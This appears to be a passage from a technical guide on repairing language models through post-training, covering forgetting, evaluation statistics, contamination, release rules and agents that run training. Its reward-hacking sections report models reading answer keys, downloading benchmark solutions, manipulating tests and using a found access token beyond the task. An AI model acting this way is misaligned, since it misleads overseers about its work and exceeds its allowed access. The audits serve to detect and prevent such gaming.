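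The researchers attribute the difference to how far training moves the model's answers on the new task. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up the following quantity over all possible answers:

old probability × ln(old probability / new probability)

Suppose a question has two equally good answers, A and B, and a wrong answer, C. The original model gives A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%. RL reinforces good answers that the model already gives, so it might end with 72%, 24% and 4%. SFT on demonstrations that all use B might end with 6%, 90% and 4%. Both trained models are right 96% of the time, but the KL divergence between the original and trained models is 0.18 after RL and 1.40 after SFT.

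A curve based on this measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. The researchers then trained the image model by SFT on correct labels chosen to stay as close as possible to its original answers, and it forgot even less than with RL. This suggests that the choice of training answers matters more than the choice between SFT and RL.

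Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) later disputed the size of RL's advantage in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, finding that SFT forgets much less with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. On a tool-use task, these settings lowered the score on the new skill by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on tests of older skills. In another experiment, SFT learned as much as GRPO with essentially no forgetting. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the learning rate separately from the source of the training answers, and also found that the learning rate determined how much the model forgot.

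*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that RL preserved more of a model's internal structure than SFT but learned the new task more slowly. Some of RL's apparent advantage may therefore come from changing the model more gently. But Shenfeld and colleagues tried many settings for both methods, so tuning may not explain all of the advantage. With either method, a team that chooses settings only by performance on the new skill risks making the model forget older ones, so it should test those before deciding which version to keep.

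### Scoring without doing the task

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. RL can make a model use an occasional shortcut more often. If the one success among the four supplier attempts came from finding the answer key in a file, its advantage of +1.73 would reinforce looking for answer keys. Verma recalls a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

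The K2 Team audited its Terminal-Bench results and flagged 24 passes. In eight of them, the model read the expected answer in the task's setup files. In five it copied the fix from a project's public source code, and in another five it used correct results visible in the files it had received. It downloaded the benchmark's own solution in four and manipulated the tests in two.

In one attempt, the model accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover. It then found an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used the benchmark's public files to complete the task. It wrote "Jackpot!", a word that appeared in four passing transcripts, all of which the audit flagged. Searching for such words is easy, but here it would have missed the other 20 cases.

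The team had made a similar mistake in its own training environments. It added a GitHub token so that the environments could download more files, but at first the token also gave access to the team's private repositories, where agents could find solutions to their tasks.

### Auditing 147 environments

Zarov and colleagues checked their 147 training environments before and during training. Every one to three days of the run, they searched tens of thousands of sessions for signs of trouble, such as attempts to open grading files or many sessions with exactly the same score. They also reconstructed the three best sessions in each environment to see what the model had actually built. They made 305 fixes in total. The table shows how many environments needed a fix for each kind of shortcut or flawed reward.

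| Problem | Environments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback revealed the answer | 60 | Failed submissions listed the hidden tests by name |
| A constant answer scored well | 16 | Printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score |
| Another program did the work | 15 | A server supposedly written in the language Rust started one written in Python |
| The solution was within reach | 14 | A project's version history contained the fix |
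| The reward favoured the wrong thing | 11 | The score rose with the number of tool calls |
| The program stored known answers | 2 | A compiler looked up the expected outputs |

When the researchers blocked one way of getting the solutions, the model often found another. After they removed the solutions from the version history of one set of coding tasks, the model fetched the code from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. It averaged 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the rest. Some tasks need the network to install software, so instead of switching it off, the researchers wrote rules about which addresses each task could reach.

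Changing the test inputs doesn't always stop an agent from using stored answers. In the compiler task, the graders renamed variables and changed the spacing in the test programs. One agent's lookup table ignored names and spacing, so it matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289. Zarov and colleagues concluded that only using new test programs for every submission would solve the problem completely.

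Constant answers are easier to deal with. In a graphics task, 93% of one group of visible test cases were supposed to fail, so a program that always reported failure would get 93% of them right. One fix is to score such cases with Youden's J:

J = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1

A program that rejects everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and one that guesses by tossing a coin also scores 0 on average. A perfect program scores 1. Before training, a team can submit blank, constant and random answers to each environment and check that they score close to zero.

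Stricter checks can also reject honest work. In 23 environments, Zarov and colleagues had to correct false alarms or results hidden from the model. They recommend testing a new check on recorded attempts before it affects any scores.

### Buying, borrowing or building environments

Few teams build every task themselves. The K2 Team took most of its reasoning tasks from public collections and some from outside vendors. General Reasoning, where Zarov and colleagues work, runs a platform for training environments. It built most of the 147 itself and took the rest from public releases.

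Nearly all of the public task collections had problems at first. In one collection, 519 of 2,698 coding tasks still had the finished code in the project. In another, 982 tasks lacked the reference programs they needed. A buyer should therefore run the supplied solution to confirm that it passes, try some worthless answers to confirm that they fail, and read a sample of the model's highest-scoring attempts.

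The number of available tasks is a poor measure of their value. The training run used 30,509 of the roughly 2.2 million tasks in the 147 environments.

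## Checking that the repair worked and broke nothing else

After training, the company's assistant answers the questions about suppliers correctly. It may have learned to apply the rules, or it may only have memorised those questions. It may also have got worse at something else. Four tests, run in this order, help a team find out:

1. **The original failures.** The team reruns the inputs that exposed the blind spot. If it also trained on them, success shows only that the training had some effect.
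2. **New items of the same kind.** Here these are fresh supplier questions, ideally from someone who has not seen the training data.
3. **Items that share the cause but look different.** If the assistant could state the supplier rules but didn't apply them, the team might give it a contract to review, an email thread that never uses the word "supplier", or cases about another rule it can state, such as how long to keep records.
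4. **A regression suite.** This is a large collection of everything else the model should still do. It should include close neighbours of the repair, such as files that staff are allowed to send.

| Original failures | New, same kind | Same cause, different look | Everything else | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | The repair did nothing, so the team should check its diagnosis |
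| Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | The model memorised the examples |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | The model learned a surface pattern, or the team misjudged the cause |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | The original items may be unusually hard or have wrong answer keys |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | The repair worked but caused a regression |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | The repair worked, as far as these tests reach |

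Teams most often skip the test items that look different, because somebody has to invent them. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why they are worth the effort. The researchers trained a small model to rewrite another model's harness, then tested the results on puzzles in both the usual format and altered ones. One training method did best in the usual format and another in the altered formats, so a team that tried only one format could have picked the wrong method. The researchers also kept 21 types of puzzle out of training. On those, the average score of a rewritten harness rose from 0.32 to 0.62, which is good evidence that the model had learned more than how to handle the puzzles it trained on.

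### Counting losses and gains separately

A model can change a great deal while its average score on a regression suite stays the same. On a suite of 1,000 questions, for example, it might now fail 60 that it used to get right and answer 60 others correctly that it used to get wrong. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore count the questions that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right.

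Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and milder than earlier research had suggested. But instruction tuning, while it improved results in mathematics, caused larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge.

Some of these losses are only lucky guesses that ran out. On a multiple-choice test with k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions lost this way as:

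(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

Here a is the accuracy before training and b is the accuracy after it. With four options and 70% accuracy both times, the model guessed right on about 10% of the questions before training, and the formula gives losses from guessing of 3% of all questions. The formula assumes that these lucky answers are no more likely than any others to be wrong after training. If the model guesses on the same questions both times, three quarters of its lucky answers will turn wrong, and the losses will be 7.5%.

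A loss may also come from the format of the answers. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained heavily on code sometimes followed the answer to a factual question with a block of code, which made the answer hard to extract. A team should read some of the answers newly marked wrong before concluding that the model has forgotten anything.

### A gain that could be chance

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan et al., 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to fill in web forms. The agent practised in a simulated web, where one language model produced each new page and another judged whether the agent had completed the task. Each version of the agent attempted the same 150 tasks three times, giving 450 results.

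The last of six updates raised the completion rate from 78.00% to 81.33%, a net gain of 15 results. Forty-eight results changed from bad to good, and 33 changed from good to bad.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, estimates how easily chance could produce such a split. It uses only the results that changed. If the update made no real difference, each change was as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b gains and c losses, the test calculates:

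(b − c)² / (b + c) = (48 − 33)² / 81 = 2.78

Chance alone produces a value at least this large about 10% of the time. The usual 5% standard requires a value above 3.84, which would have taken 50 gains and 31 losses. The net gain of 15 could therefore be chance.

The evidence is even weaker because the test treats the 81 changes as independent, but they come from three runs on the same tasks, and 50 of the 150 tasks are close variants of eight originals. In the extreme case where a task's three results always changed together, there would be only 16 independent gains and 11 independent losses, and chance would produce a split that uneven about a third of the time. All three runs also used the same trained model, so they don't test whether repeating the training would bring the same gain.

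The earlier updates were just as mixed. Each of the first three improved 23 to 28 of the 150 tasks and worsened 19 to 21. Over the last three updates, the overall score rose two points, but three of the five task groups got worse. Most of the gain came from tasks that required a calculation, where completion rose from 63.33% to 86.67%.

The evidence for the first three updates together is much stronger. Hashmi and colleagues also ran those versions in a real browser, where a program checked the submitted form. The success rate rose from 25.56% (115 of 450 runs) to 44.44% (200 of 450). In the simulator, the same updates had added only 4.44 percentage points. The simulator had accepted badly formed actions that the browser rejected, and the agent learned to make fewer of them. They did not run the last update in the browser, so the doubt about it remains.

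### Detecting small losses

The same test can find regressions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version, which calculates the chance of seeing at least this many losses among the changed results if the model had not got worse.

Comparing results question by question is far more sensitive than comparing two averages. When Kübler and colleagues compressed parts of Llama 3.1 8B's computation, its accuracy fell by only 0.79 points. That drop would have looked like noise if the two scores had been treated as independent, but a paired test, which compares the answers to each question, gave a probability of about 0.002% for such a result by chance.

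A model's answers can change even when nobody has altered the model. Tiny rounding errors vary with the hardware and with the other requests the computer is processing, and they can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A release rule that forbids any regression could therefore reject an identical copy of the current model.

### When the model has seen the test

Contamination is overlap between training data and test items. It made one of ABot-ER's planning scores unreliable, and it has also spoiled tests that the whole industry relied on.

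SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model receives code and a bug report, and has to write a fix, which hidden tests then check. Some tests should fail before the fix and pass after it, while others should pass both times, to show that nothing else broke. OpenAI published this version in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

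One reason was that many of the hidden tests were unfair. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description left out. If nobody could solve the flawed problems honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

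The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Contamination matters more when the tests are unfair, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply a function name that the tests require but the problem description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them referred to a setting that the project introduced in a later release.

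OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of those tasks reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the score.

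A team can search its training data for test items and their sources. It can also give the model the first half of an item and see whether it supplies the rest. Neither check catches everything, especially when the team did not pretrain the model. The most direct check is to write new items of similar difficulty and see whether the model scores as well on them.

### When a test has steered too many rounds

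A test can also become less reliable without any of its items entering the training data. Whenever a team uses a score to decide which version to keep or what to train on next, the next version depends a little on the particular items in that test. After many rounds, the score partly reflects how well the team's choices fit those items.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways that repeatedly testing and selecting candidates produces false gains. Choosing the best of several candidates favours those that scored well by luck. Testing in many rounds gives false gains more opportunities to appear by chance. Later candidates also adapt to earlier results on the same test items, which the standard corrections for repeated testing do not cover.

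In one experiment, a language model spent 200 rounds proposing changes to a program that predicts the type of tree cover on a piece of land. Each change was accepted or rejected using the same 2,000 examples, and its real effect was measured on 50,000 others. Under the simplest rule, which accepted whichever candidate scored best, 19% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. Under another rule, the figure was 20.7%.

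Even so, the simplest rule produced a good program, which ended 7.04 points better than the original. The overused test overstated that gain by only 0.43 points and was misleading mainly about individual changes. That is tolerable when a change takes almost no resources, but a false gain in a foundation model can waste a training run and introduce regressions.

Sun and colleagues' own method, REUSE, tells the system proposing changes only whether it accepted one, not the score. It also demands stronger evidence as the rounds go by. With one candidate per round, and leaving out a share of the budget that REUSE reserves for estimating the total gain, the chance of a false acceptance in any one round must stay below:

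δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)]

Here α is the risk of any false acceptance that the team will tolerate over the whole series, t is the round number, and p is the number of changes accepted so far. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways those acceptances could have been spread over the earlier rounds. The search learns only the decisions from the test, so allowing for every possible sequence of decisions covers everything it could have learned.

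With α at 5%, the limit in the first round is 1.25%. If 81 results changed, as in the web-form case, a version would need at least 52 gains against 29 losses. By the tenth round, after three acceptances, it would need at least 63 gains against 18 losses. In the experiment, REUSE accepted no false improvements, and its final program was about as good, 7.02 points above the original. But with a small test, the limit soon becomes too strict to detect modest gains, and the team then needs new items.

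Researchers disagree about how fast tests wear out in practice. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and chose settings such as the learning rate either on separate data or on the test itself. Choosing on the test inflated the scores, but in 20 of the 24 comparisons in their main results, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of the models hardly changed. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which improvements on old tests mostly carried over to new ones.

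These findings are reassuring for a team that only picks settings. A repair cycle passes on much more information from the test, because people read the failures and write training data about them. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows mathematically that when a benchmark has a small, fixed number of separate scores, the number of items it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With more scores, it can grow with the square root, so that a hundred times as many submissions require ten times as many items. Detailed breakdowns are the most useful results for finding blind spots, but they also make a test unreliable after fewer submissions, so a team should use different items for diagnosis and for release decisions.

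### Training for the test or for the task

Training can also resemble a test closely without copying it. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) argues that this is now normal. Somebody publishes a hard benchmark, developers build training data and practice environments that resemble it, and models do well on it within a year or so. The paper interprets the higher scores mostly as a sign that developers have added the benchmark's kind of problem to the training data.

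In one experiment, researchers skipped pretraining and trained models with random initial parameters only on worked solutions to mathematics or programming problems. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 51% of the problems in LiveCodeBench V5, a test of competitive programming, compared with 60.3% for a model that had also been fully pretrained. The makers of the training data had filtered out problems that resembled the test, so copying is unlikely to explain the result. But models trained on only one of the two subjects did badly at the other, even when they had been pretrained.

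Hassid and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment has limits. Competition problems require little knowledge of the world, and the study did not include reinforcement learning. The models also solved problems they had never seen, which is a real but narrow skill.

Training a model to do a task is legitimate if people need that task done, and every repair in this cycle moves the training data towards tasks the model fails. A team goes wrong when it presents the score as evidence of a broader ability than the one it trained. K2-Horizon's large gain on Terminal-Bench came after the model had imitated sessions from that test's harness. A customer who uses the same harness gets the full benefit, but one who uses different software may get much less.

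To tell the two cases apart, a team has to check whether the gain also appears on problems from another source, in another harness and, most importantly, in the judgement of people who need the work. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four people who maintain the software projects behind SWE-bench to review AI-written fixes that had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. By contrast, the web-form agent's success in a real browser is evidence of genuine improvement, because a program confirmed that the agent had submitted the right values.

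### A release rule

A team should write its release rule before training starts, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results. It could look like this:

1. **Keep a hidden test.** Developers may read and train on the development tests. Someone outside the training team runs the hidden test and reports only whether the new version passed.
2. **Require a real gain.** The new version must beat the current one on hidden items of the same kind and on hidden items that look different, by a paired test such as McNemar's.
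3. **Limit regressions.** The results must rule out an overall loss of more than one point on the regression suite. The team also names a few abilities that must not get worse, and retests any that appear to have done so on fresh items.
4. **Replace the hidden test on a schedule,** for example every three months or after ten decisions, whichever comes first. Old items become development tests.
5. **Keep a way back.** The previous checkpoint stays ready to use, together with the instructions and harness that belong to it.

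If there are several checkpoints, the hidden items should be used to score the chosen one but not to choose it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) builds this separation into its method. If ten checkpoints are equally good and any two of them differ on 10% of 400 questions, the best score among them will be about 1.7 points too high on average.

The limit on regressions works only if the suite is large enough. Using Kübler and colleagues' formula for the variation between two versions of equal accuracy, the loss that a team cannot rule out is roughly:

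observed loss + 1.645 × √(f/N)

Here N is the number of questions and f is the share whose result changed. If 10% changed, a suite of 500 questions cannot rule out a loss of 2.3 points, even when both versions have the same score. The suite needs about 6,200 questions for an equally good version to pass a one-point limit 80% of the time. A team with a smaller suite has to accept a looser limit or collect more questions. Finding "no significant loss" does not prove that there was none.

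When the hidden test changes, the team should run both the current and new versions of the model on the new test. The comparison then stays fair even if the new test is harder than the old one.

Some failures appear only when people use the new version, so the team needs a way to return to the previous one. Before release, the team should decide what would trigger a return, such as a doubling of a certain kind of complaint, and who can order it. It should also practise the switch, because other software may already depend on the new version's output format. Returning to the previous version also restores the old blind spot, so the team may need a temporary repair until the next version is ready.

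## Running many rounds, and letting AI agents run them

For each new round, a team has to decide which model to train. Qwen-CUA starts every round from the same checkpoint, so improvements carry over only through the data. Continuing from the latest model instead takes less computing time.

### Six rounds on a robot model

The team behind *ABot-ER* used both approaches. The table shows three of the five abilities it tracked.

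| Version | Trained from | Main change | Spatial questions | Pointing | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | – | – | 35.26 | 35.25 | 33.07 |
| Round 1 | Pretrained model | First joint training on questions and plans | 62.32 | 50.58 | 35.23 |
| Round 2 | Pretrained model | Four times as much data, balanced across tests | 61.41 | 57.39 | 32.98 |
| Round 3 | Pretrained model | Plans checked in simulators | 62.70 | 42.15 | 41.86 (contaminated) |
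| Round 4 | Pretrained model | Contaminated sources removed | 62.11 | 47.80 | 42.96 |
| Round 5 | Round 4 | More pointing and planning data | 62.88 | 51.73 | 46.89 |
| Round 6 | Round 4 | One clean dataset in place of scattered repairs | 63.42 | 66.13 | 45.57 |
| Released model | Pretrained model | Two training stages on repaired data | 64.10 | 67.06 | 41.61 |

The scores are only a rough guide, because the amount of training varied widely and the team sometimes changed how it ran the tests. But round 1 added 27 points on spatial questions, and all the later work combined added fewer than two. The other large gains followed corrections to basic faults in the data. One such fault was that round 2 had only 14 planning examples tied to the simulators used in two of the planning tests. Pointing scores jumped in round 6, after the team had repaired contradictory labels in the pointing data.

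Once the basic faults were gone, gains were smaller and came with losses. Between rounds 5 and 6, the score on one planning test rose by 8.7 points, while scores on the other two fell by 8.0 and 4.7. The released model was 0.93 points better than round 6 at pointing and 3.96 points worse at planning.

The team's rule against regressions compared each model with the checkpoint its training had started from. The last stage of training raised the released model's planning score from 39.43 to 41.61, so the model passed, even though the round 6 model had scored 45.57. A team that switches between branches like this should also compare each new version with the best earlier one.

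### One training run on the final data

The ABot-ER team also tested whether the model needed all that training. It took two models with a common ancestor and trained both on the final data. One had no other post-training after the ancestor, while the other had gone through six post-training rounds, with five times as much training in total.

| Tests | One round | Six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nine question-answering and pointing tests | 64.44 | 63.98 |
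| Writing a complete plan | 66.34 | 63.52 |
| Interactive planning, ALFRED | 25.00 | 30.00 |
| Interactive planning, Habitat | 48.67 | 51.67 |
| Average of all twelve tests | 60.00 | 60.09 |

The averages are almost the same, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the improved data and little from the long sequence of updates. The six-round model did better at interactive planning, but its lead on ALFRED is 15 of 300 tasks and could be due to chance.

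The team still needed the earlier rounds to discover what was wrong with the data. But once the data are good, a team can reuse them. The ABot-ER team trained four other models, with between 2 billion and 35 billion parameters, on the same data without diagnosing each one separately. Their averages ranged from 49.93 to 62.57, though the team did not test whether separate diagnoses would have raised them.

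Better data can also make an earlier workaround unnecessary. ABot-ER uses small sets of extra parameters that switch on for particular kinds of task, to keep different answer formats from interfering with one another. On a 35-billion-parameter model, these raised the average score by 1.36 points while the training data still contained conflicting formats. After the team repaired the data, the model did slightly better without them on most measures, although they still helped it write complete plans. The two datasets also differed in other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it is a reason to retest old workarounds from time to time.

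### Thirty-four rounds on a small model

In *MM-DataLoop*, Peng, Ju and colleagues (2026) started every round from the same model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, so that only the data could carry improvements forward. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small model that answers questions about pictures. In each round, the researchers and a language model studied the scores on five tests, consulted rules recorded in earlier rounds, and changed the training data. They then trained a new set of LoRA parameters on the original model.

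The average score rose 5.32 points, from 57.72 to 63.04. It had already reached 62.04 in round 17, so the second half of the search added only one point.

Some early rounds did much worse than the untrained model. In round 2, the researchers added 30,000 picture descriptions with an average length of 910 characters, and the average score fell to 44.70. Scores on two short-answer tests dropped by about 25 points each. In round 3, a program put the image markers in the wrong place. The researchers later added an automatic check for this error and did not record it again.

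Language models also gave misleading diagnoses. One rated 82.6% of 192,000 mathematics examples as low quality, mainly because their answers were short. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring examples, along with another group, the average fell by 0.64 points.

About 69% of the total gain came from one multiple-choice test, MMBench, where the score rose from 55.11 to 73.54. Scores on the other four tests rose by two points on average, though two fell slightly. A breakdown of round 29 by answer format showed average gains of 3.68 points on groups of questions with answer options and average losses of 2.14 points on groups that required a free answer. The model may therefore have learned more about choosing between options than about understanding pictures.

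The case for selecting data is stronger. Training on the round 29 dataset of 141,052 examples led to a score of 62.95. Training on the full pool of 496,933 examples led to only 60.10, despite three times as many training steps. Removing duplicates, empty entries and broken files from the full pool did not help, and the score was 60.06.

### Guided changes against random ones

Peng and colleagues compared eight of their guided rounds with two sets of eight random changes to find out whether diagnosis was helping. All three searches started from the data from round 23, which had scored 62.46.

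| Search | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by test results and recorded rules | 62.95 | 62.13 |
| Random, using all the kinds of change found so far | 62.64 | 62.35 |
| Random, using only those known before round 23 | 62.73 | 62.24 |

Guided search found the best dataset, but random search had the higher average. None of these differences is strong evidence that one method is better. Each search tried eight changes, so if the methods were equally good, guided search would still have a 50% chance of finding a better dataset than any one random search. All three averages were below the starting score, and seven of the eight guided changes made the data worse.

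The one success, round 29, removed 9,967 examples that a language model had flagged as unsupported by their pictures. This raised the score by 0.49 points. But removing the same number of examples at random raised it by 0.28 points on average over three tries, and the best of these scored 62.93, 0.02 points below round 29.

Diagnosis is probably most useful when something is clearly broken, as in rounds 2 and 3. By round 23, the large faults were gone, and the remaining differences were so small that chance could easily hide the value of a good diagnosis. The comparison doesn't cover the first 23 rounds, which produced most of the gain. A team can run a similar check by making a few random changes of the same size as its targeted repairs. If the random changes do as well, the team should put its effort elsewhere.

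The same five tests guided the search and scored it, with no separate test at the end, so the top score of 63.04 is probably a little too high. Two other rounds scored within 0.09 points of it.

### Training on a model's own output

Many repairs use text that the model itself has written, such as replay data. If the model has a bad habit, each round might strengthen it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this by giving models one of seven traits, including flattery, hopelessness and a superstitious belief in luck. Each model then wrote the training data for the next one. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.)

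With supervised fine-tuning, the traits usually stayed the same or faded. Each new model started from the original one and learned the trait only by imitation, which is imperfect. For example, if each model kept 90% of the previous model's trait strength, about 35% would remain after ten rounds. With enough examples per round, the traits in the experiment lasted at least 20 rounds without growing.

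The researchers counted a trait as having grown if its score, out of 100, later rose at least 15 points above its level in the first model with the trait. When they trained models on documents instead of conversations, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth in ordinary fine-tuning was also hard to reproduce. The belief in luck grew in one run that began with 24 examples, but adding two more examples made it fade. Repeating that run's later rounds ten times with different random choices never reproduced the growth.

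With preference training, by contrast, the traits often grew until they were extreme. In each round, the researchers trained the latest model further on pairs that treated its answers as better than the original model's, which pushed it in the same direction every time. When each round started again from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing.

When a trait grew, it usually made the answers worse in other ways. In one case, a model replied almost entirely in lucky emojis. Preference training did less visible damage, so a team could more easily miss the change. The experiments used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, but they give teams another reason to restart from an earlier checkpoint when repeating preference training.

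### When a run cannot be repeated

Pretraining can take months, so restarting it is rarely an option. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how a team training a 30-billion-parameter model split the cycle of building, testing and repairing into smaller ones that they could repeat with less compute. Before the main run of 11.8 trillion tokens, they did two trial runs, which they stopped after 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. AI agents searched the logs for odd measurements and traced each one to the software, the settings or the data.

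The model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. In the second trial, some sub-networks in two layers received far too many tokens, but the average over all layers looked normal. An agent could find this by checking each layer. In about a month, the agents helped resolve five faults that involved more than one part of the system.

After training on 1 trillion tokens, the average score on 22 tests was 47.78 in the first trial, 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. The developers changed many things between runs, so the agents' diagnoses account for only part of the improvement. The team also recorded every cause it had ruled out, so that nobody would investigate it again.

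### Agents that follow written procedures

Some agents run the cycle themselves. Pioneer Agent, for example, finds and repairs faults in small models. Several recent benchmarks measure how well agents do this. In PostTrainBench, an agent gets one graphics processor and ten hours to improve a small pretrained model's score on a given test.

In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents do better with procedures written by people. Their system gives the agent standard scripts and instructions for preparing data, training, testing and keeping records. For example, the agent has to inspect the test's answer format before making training examples, and read 15 randomly chosen answers after each test.

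The procedures raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.21 to 26.94, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.13 to 19.58. The untrained models scored 7.53, and versions post-trained by the models' makers scored 51.14. The makers had no ten-hour limit, so part of their lead comes from resources rather than skill.

On one of the four models, the score was 32.6 with the full set of procedures and 26.7 with none. It fell to 20.2 without the training procedures, and to about 24 without either the testing procedures or the procedures for records and planning. An incomplete set can therefore be worse than none, although chance may explain some of these differences.

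Most attempts produced no lasting improvement. With the full procedures, the agent trained and tested 111 times and kept seven improvements. Across the recorded runs, agents continued from their best checkpoint 322 times and restarted from the original model 133 times. Continuing from the best checkpoint makes sense with only ten hours available, but side effects can build up in a longer project.

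### Agents that can change the whole system

*VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom. An agent could change the training data and the training program, and in two of the five tasks also the harness. It had eight graphics processors and 16 to 24 hours to improve a 9-billion-parameter model. It could see results on a validation set, but the final score came from hidden test questions in a separate system. The researchers hid the test partly because agents in PostTrainBench had sometimes trained on test data.

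The starting model averaged 22.7% over the five tasks, and the version its makers post-trained averaged 47.3%. The six agents reached between 31% and 38.3%, so the best closed about 63% of the gap between those two models.

GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% on software repairs, close to the 55.4% scored by the makers' version. After the first training run, it read the failed attempts and found that the harness was using the wrong copy of Python. Fixing this raised the number of solved validation tasks from 45 to 55 out of 150, with no further training. Training on more examples then made no difference after one pass but raised the number to 68 after two.

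GPT-5.6 Sol had more trouble with a set of terminal tasks. In three attempts, it tried to continue training from a checkpoint it had trained earlier but gave the software the wrong folder, so the software started from random parameters instead. The model from the last of these attempts solved none of the 50 validation tasks. After the agent corrected the folder and changed nothing else, the model solved 12 of 50. Testing the loaded model before training would have exposed the error.

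Despite the correction, the model scored 8.9% on the hidden test, which used different tasks. This was the same score as before the agent began. Leading on the validation set generally did not predict leading on the hidden test. In mathematics, the same agent had the best validation score, 59.2%, but scored 50.8% on the hidden questions, while another agent scored 63.3%.

Agents mostly filtered data, matched its format to the task and adjusted settings such as the learning rate. They rarely changed the training method itself.

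### Agents against published recipes

In *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had agents build six parts of an AI system, starting from very little code and without internet access. They tested 11 combinations of model and harness and, for comparison, ran existing human-built systems on the same hardware. The best agent was Anthropic's Opus 5.5, working in Claude Code.

| Task | Existing system | Opus 5.5 | Agents that beat the existing system |
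|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (prediction error, lower is better) | 14.17 | 12.77 | 4 of 11 |
| Mid-training (accuracy after a fixed RL stage) | 17.5% | 31.9% | 3 of 11 |
| RL for a coding agent (tasks solved) | 53.9% | 53.3% | 0 of 11 |
| Serving a large model (simulated income per GPU-hour) | $8.18 | $11.52 | 2 of 11 |
| Building a coding harness (score) | 0.438 | 0.468 | 1 of 11 |
| Running 28 models on a cluster (score) | 0.460 | 0.510 | 2 of 11 |

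Zhou and colleagues score each agent by dividing each of its six results by the existing system's result and averaging the ratios (for pretraining, they invert the ratio). Opus 5.5 scored 1.25, and the other ten agents averaged 0.60. Without the mid-training result, Opus 5.5 would score about 1.14.

Weaker agents can also choose badly in mid-training. Four of the 11 agents produced a model that did worse than one with no mid-training. All four were among the five agents that trained their models on the fewest tokens. Opus 5.5 drew 97% of its tokens from worked reasoning.

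These results look much better than those from VibeTraining-Bench, partly because the standard of comparison is different. Here, the existing training recipes were run with the same 12 hours and four processors as the agents had. In VibeTraining-Bench, the agents were compared with a finished product whose makers had far more resources. Opus 5.5 can therefore match good published methods when time and hardware are limited, but the experiment doesn't show that it could replace a company's full post-training work.

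### Running known steps and inventing new ones

Known methods are enough to do well on all of these benchmarks. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested how well agents do AI research. In its earlier experiments, agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they focused too much on existing proposals for code changes. This time, it gave them no internet access. Some models chose and ran experiments much better than others, but none produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones.

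Agents can already run post-training with little guidance. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, on its own from a fairly vague prompt.

Most repairs need only known steps, such as finding weak skills, checking labels, generating examples and comparing checkpoints, and an agent can do many of these faster than a person. A team that delegates them should keep the final test where the agent can't access it, and judge the work by that test rather than by the agent's account. The team should expect less help from the agent when every known repair has failed to fix a fault.

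## How reliable repeated repair can make a model

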